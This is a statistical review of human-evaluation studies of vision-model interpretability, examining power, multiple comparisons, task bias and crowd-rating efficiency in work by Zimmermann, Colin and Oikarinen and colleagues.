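Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people find the parts of an image model easier to understand when the model is larger or was trained on more images. They compared nine models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They sampled 84 units from each model, each either a neuron or a channel (one neuron's pattern applied at every position in the image). They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so the average score gives every layer equal weight, however many units it has.

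In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then had to say which of two new images strongly activated the unit. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gives 0.5. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images generated to activate the unit.

In the pilot, the first authors and other lab members did the task for two of the models. The gap between the models was 0.10 and the standard deviation was 0.15, so Cohen's d was 0.67. Zimmermann and colleagues also decided that a gap of 0.10 would matter in practice, which makes it their smallest difference of interest.

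They planned for up to five Mann-Whitney tests, so they set the significance level at 0.05/5 = 0.01, and they wanted 95% power. A standard power calculator gave 86 units per model. The formula for separate samples comes close:

n = 2 × (2.576 + 1.645)² × 0.15²/0.10² ≈ 80

Here 2.576 and 1.645 replace the usual 1.96 and 0.84 because the significance level is stricter and the power is higher. Using the t-distribution adds about two units, for a total of 82. The Mann-Whitney test is 95.5% as efficient as the t-test when scores are normally distributed, so it needs about 86 units (82/0.955).

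They also wanted each unit's score to have a standard deviation of no more than 0.10 from the limited number of answers. With 30 answers per unit, this standard deviation is at most √(0.25/30), or 0.091. Each participant could do 40 main trials, so 86 units would have needed 64.5 participants. They settled on 84 units and 63 participants for each model and type of reference image.

The experiments cost about $12,000. Of 133,310 responses, only 76,000 passed all the quality checks, which looked for inattentive, very fast or repeat participants. A similar study would need to budget for many more responses than the power calculation requires.

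### Thirty-six comparisons instead of five

All nine models scored around 80% with photographs as references, and few pairs differed significantly. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the models do not differ in practically relevant ways, and that neither larger models nor larger training sets help.

But nine models make 36 pairs, not five. The study compared the pairs with the Conover test, which uses ranks, as the Mann-Whitney test does, and applied Holm's correction. Holm's strictest threshold for 36 tests is 0.05/36 = 0.0014, which requires a gap of about 3.2 standard errors. The next table gives the power with 84 units per model, assuming the pilot's standard deviation and the efficiency of the Mann-Whitney test.

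| True gap | One test at 5% | As planned, at 1% | Strictest of 36 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 32% | 14% |

The study could still detect the gap it was designed for, but it would usually miss a gap half that size. Detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80% power after the correction would take about 310 units per model. Power may also have been lower than the table shows, because the pilot used lab members and the main study used crowd workers. If the workers guessed on a tenth of the trials, a true gap of 0.10 would shrink to 0.09, and power would fall to about 73%.

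A non-significant pair therefore doesn't show that two models are equally interpretable. An equivalence test with the 0.10 limit would support the paper's conclusion more directly. The standard error of a gap between two models is about 0.023, so the 90% interval is the gap plus or minus 0.038, and any pair with an observed gap below 0.062 would pass. For example, a ResNet-50 scored 83% and a ViT-B/32 scored 80%, so the interval for their gap runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, which rules out a difference of 0.10 but not one of 0.05. The claim that all 36 gaps are below 0.10 would require every pair to pass, so it needs no correction for multiple tests.

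The same number of answers would have compared models more precisely if spread over more units. Spreading a model's 2,520 answers over 315 units, with eight answers per unit, would cut the standard error by about a third and raise the power to detect a gap of 0.05 from 14% to about 52%. This assumes that the 0.15 is the standard deviation of scores based on 30 answers each. However, scores for individual units, which Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted to study, would be less precise.

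The results also depend on how easy the task was. The two new images came from the extremes of each unit's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues retested two models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. Models that score similarly on the easiest trials could differ on harder ones.

### Scores above chance without the key images

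Colin and colleagues also object that a participant can sometimes find the right answer by elimination. For example, if one of the two new images shows corn and so do the images that activate the unit least, the participant can infer that the other new image is right without knowing what the unit responds to.

They tested this on two of the nine models by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should carry almost no information about what activates the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

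The 6.4-point gap between these baselines is probably real. It is about four standard errors if every answer is independent, and nearly three if the control used 84 units per model and the units' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15.

Subtracting the baselines reverses the order of the two models. ResNet-50 scored 3 points higher than ViT-B/32 in the original study, but it was only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its own.

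The reversed order is not well established either. The original lead was only about 1.3 standard errors. The new lead of 3 to 4 points has a standard error of roughly 3.3 points if the errors in the scores and the baselines are unrelated. The order also depends on subtracting the baseline. If each model's gain is instead divided by the most it could have gained, ResNet-50 gets 23/40, or 57.5%, and ViT-B/32 gets 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, which is practically a tie.

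The control is much better evidence that the task measures something besides understanding, and that the size of this bias differs between models. As with a biased scorer, a larger sample makes a false result more likely. If elimination added 6.4 points to the score of one of two equally interpretable models, a single test at the 5% level would find a significant difference 77% of the time with 84 units per model, and more than 99% of the time with 310. Running a small control like this one before the main study can reveal the problem.

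### A new task and six models

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating options. Both use SAE features from the final layer of six image models. In one task, participants see images that activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where it is active, and click where they expect it to be active in a new image. Their clicks receive a localizability score, scaled so that chance is 50. In the other task, participants describe the feature in words. A separate model rates how well each description fits the feature's images (plausibility), and a second score measures how similar different people's descriptions are (agreement).

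The clicking task used 559 images and the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction on each image. This broad design was chosen after a pilot on features and repeated trials. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants in total. The table shows the median scores.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
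| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the last four, which they call foundation models, are less interpretable than a supervised model (one trained on labelled images) of the same size. ViT-B's lead over each of them was significant (p < 0.001). The test treated the models' scores as unrelated samples, although the features came from the same 559 images. A test paired by image might have been more sensitive.

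The differences between models are small compared with the spread within each one. The overall test statistic implies that the choice of model explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in localizability ranks, depending on whether the test counted clicks or features, so knowing which model a feature comes from helps little in predicting whether that feature is interpretable.

The size of ViT-B's lead also depends on the heatmaps. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from a second method for locating a feature in an image. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

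The broader claim about foundation models is based on a comparison with one supervised model of the same size. Even if ViT-S counts as a second, six models are too few to test the claim when each model is one data point. There are 15 ways to pick two models from six, so the two supervised models would take the top two places by chance one time in 15 (p = 0.067). This is the most extreme result possible, so a test based on ranks could not have reached significance.

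### Correlations across six models

According to the abstract, interpretability "does not correlate with downstream task performance on any benchmark". The correlation between localizability and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, was −0.48 (p = 0.33).

With six models, a correlation must be beyond ±0.81 to be significant. The next table gives the approximate power.

| True correlation | Power with six models |
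|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.92 | 80% |

To put a confidence interval around a correlation r, one usually converts r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, and then converts the ends of the interval back. For a correlation of −0.48 with six models, the 95% interval runs from −0.93 to 0.54. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, no relation, or a moderate positive one. All six correlations with classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. These correlations aren't independent evidence because they come from the same six models, but they give little reason to think that capability and interpretability are unrelated. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models.

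The significant correlations need caution too. Localizability, plausibility and agreement correlated at 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82, respectively, with locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. All three interpretability scores also correlated at about 0.85 with how well a model's broad categories match human judgements of similarity. But the main text reports 27 such correlations, and only the 0.99 remains significant after Holm's correction. The others may be real but are probably exaggerated, as significant results from small samples tend to be.

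Colin and colleagues call these Spearman correlations, which use ranks. With six models and no ties, the highest possible Spearman correlation below 1 is 0.94, so the 0.99 suggests that they are Pearson correlations, which one unusual model can strongly influence. Colin and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix, but not in the abstract, that having only six models limits the statistical power.

### Making each human answer count

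The studies above measure how interpretable a unit or feature is. To compare methods that write descriptions, people also have to judge whether each description is right. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (*Beyond Top Activations*, 2026) wanted to measure how a neuron's activation correlates with the presence of the described concept across 50,000 images. Having three raters judge each image would cost about $600 per description.

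Having people rate randomly chosen images costs less, but a small sample often contains no example of a rare concept, just as random texts often miss a rare feature. The correlation is the average of aᵢ × cᵢ, where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and cᵢ indicates whether the concept is present, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images with large products, positive or negative, affect the correlation most, so the best plan is to pick each image with probability proportional to its product's absolute value.

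The true cᵢ is unknown before people have rated the images, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, is used to estimate it. Four fifths of the sampling probability is distributed according to this estimate, and one fifth is spread evenly over all the images. Each answer is then weighted to correct for the uneven selection, so an image that was 20 times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counts a twentieth as much.

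A bad guess therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not systematically favour any description. The savings depend on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% when SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly. When SigLIP was close to guessing, the error was 27% with either method.

The second problem is that crowd workers make mistakes, about 23% of the time in a test on images with known labels. For a rare concept, most yes answers will then be wrong. A majority vote treats two yes answers out of three the same as three out of three. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present:

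odds of presence = prior odds × (0.77/0.23)^(yes answers − no answers)

If the concept has a 5% chance of being present before anyone answers, three yes answers raise that chance to 66%, but two yes answers and one no raise it only to 15%. The starting chance, called the prior, can be the same for every image (a uniform prior) or come from SigLIP.

This assumes that raters make independent mistakes at the same rate on every image. A version that let the error rate vary did no better. But the 23% error rate was measured on clear concepts, such as types of animal, and the descriptions in the main study were often vaguer. Raters also agreed less in the main study, scoring 0.19 to 0.27 compared with 0.40 in the test, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The error rate in the main study may therefore have been higher than 23%.

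The final estimates are that choosing images this way cuts the number needed about 13-fold and modelling the mistakes cuts the number of ratings about 3-fold, for a combined reduction of about 40-fold. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put the reductions at 30-fold and 5-fold and the error rate at 13%, based partly on a crowd test with only five neurons. The later test used ten neurons and twice as many images for each, but that is still so few neurons that the estimated reductions are rough. The main study also grew, from two ratings of 90 images per description to three ratings of 180.

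### A winner that depends on the prior

The main study compared five explanation methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image models, at a cost of $2,160. Linear Explanations performed best. It chooses from a fixed list the concept whose presence, as estimated by SigLIP, best predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range. Two newer methods based on language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific.

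The closest competitor to Linear Explanations in most of the results was CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to concepts using the image-text model CLIP. The table gives average correlations and the published p-values for Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect.

| Model | Prior | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.002 |
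| ResNet-50 | Uniform | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.004 |
| ViT-B/16 | Uniform | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.43 |

Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is significant only when SigLIP supplies the prior, and Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to help produce its descriptions. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, the same mistake can affect both the description and its score. Replacing the prior with one from SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but SigLIP 2 is from the same model family and may make the same mistakes. The uniform prior keeps SigLIP's mistakes out of the ratings, but its scores are noisier. Linear Explanations also had the highest average on both models with the uniform prior, so it may well be the best method, but the evidence that it beats CLIP-Dissect is weak.

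A paired test could detect smaller differences, because all five methods described the same 100 neurons. The published tests treat each method's scores as a separate sample. If the two methods' scores correlate at 0.5, pairing would make the lead on ResNet-50 with the uniform prior significant (p ≈ 0.02). The lead on ViT-B/16 would still be well within what chance could produce.

More human answers would also help. In the crowd test with known labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per description with the uniform prior, but the main study collected only 540. Human answers without SigLIP's prior became the most accurate option above about 1,000 per description. At $0.004 per answer, collecting 1,000 per description would have cost about $4,000 for the whole study, less than twice the actual cost.
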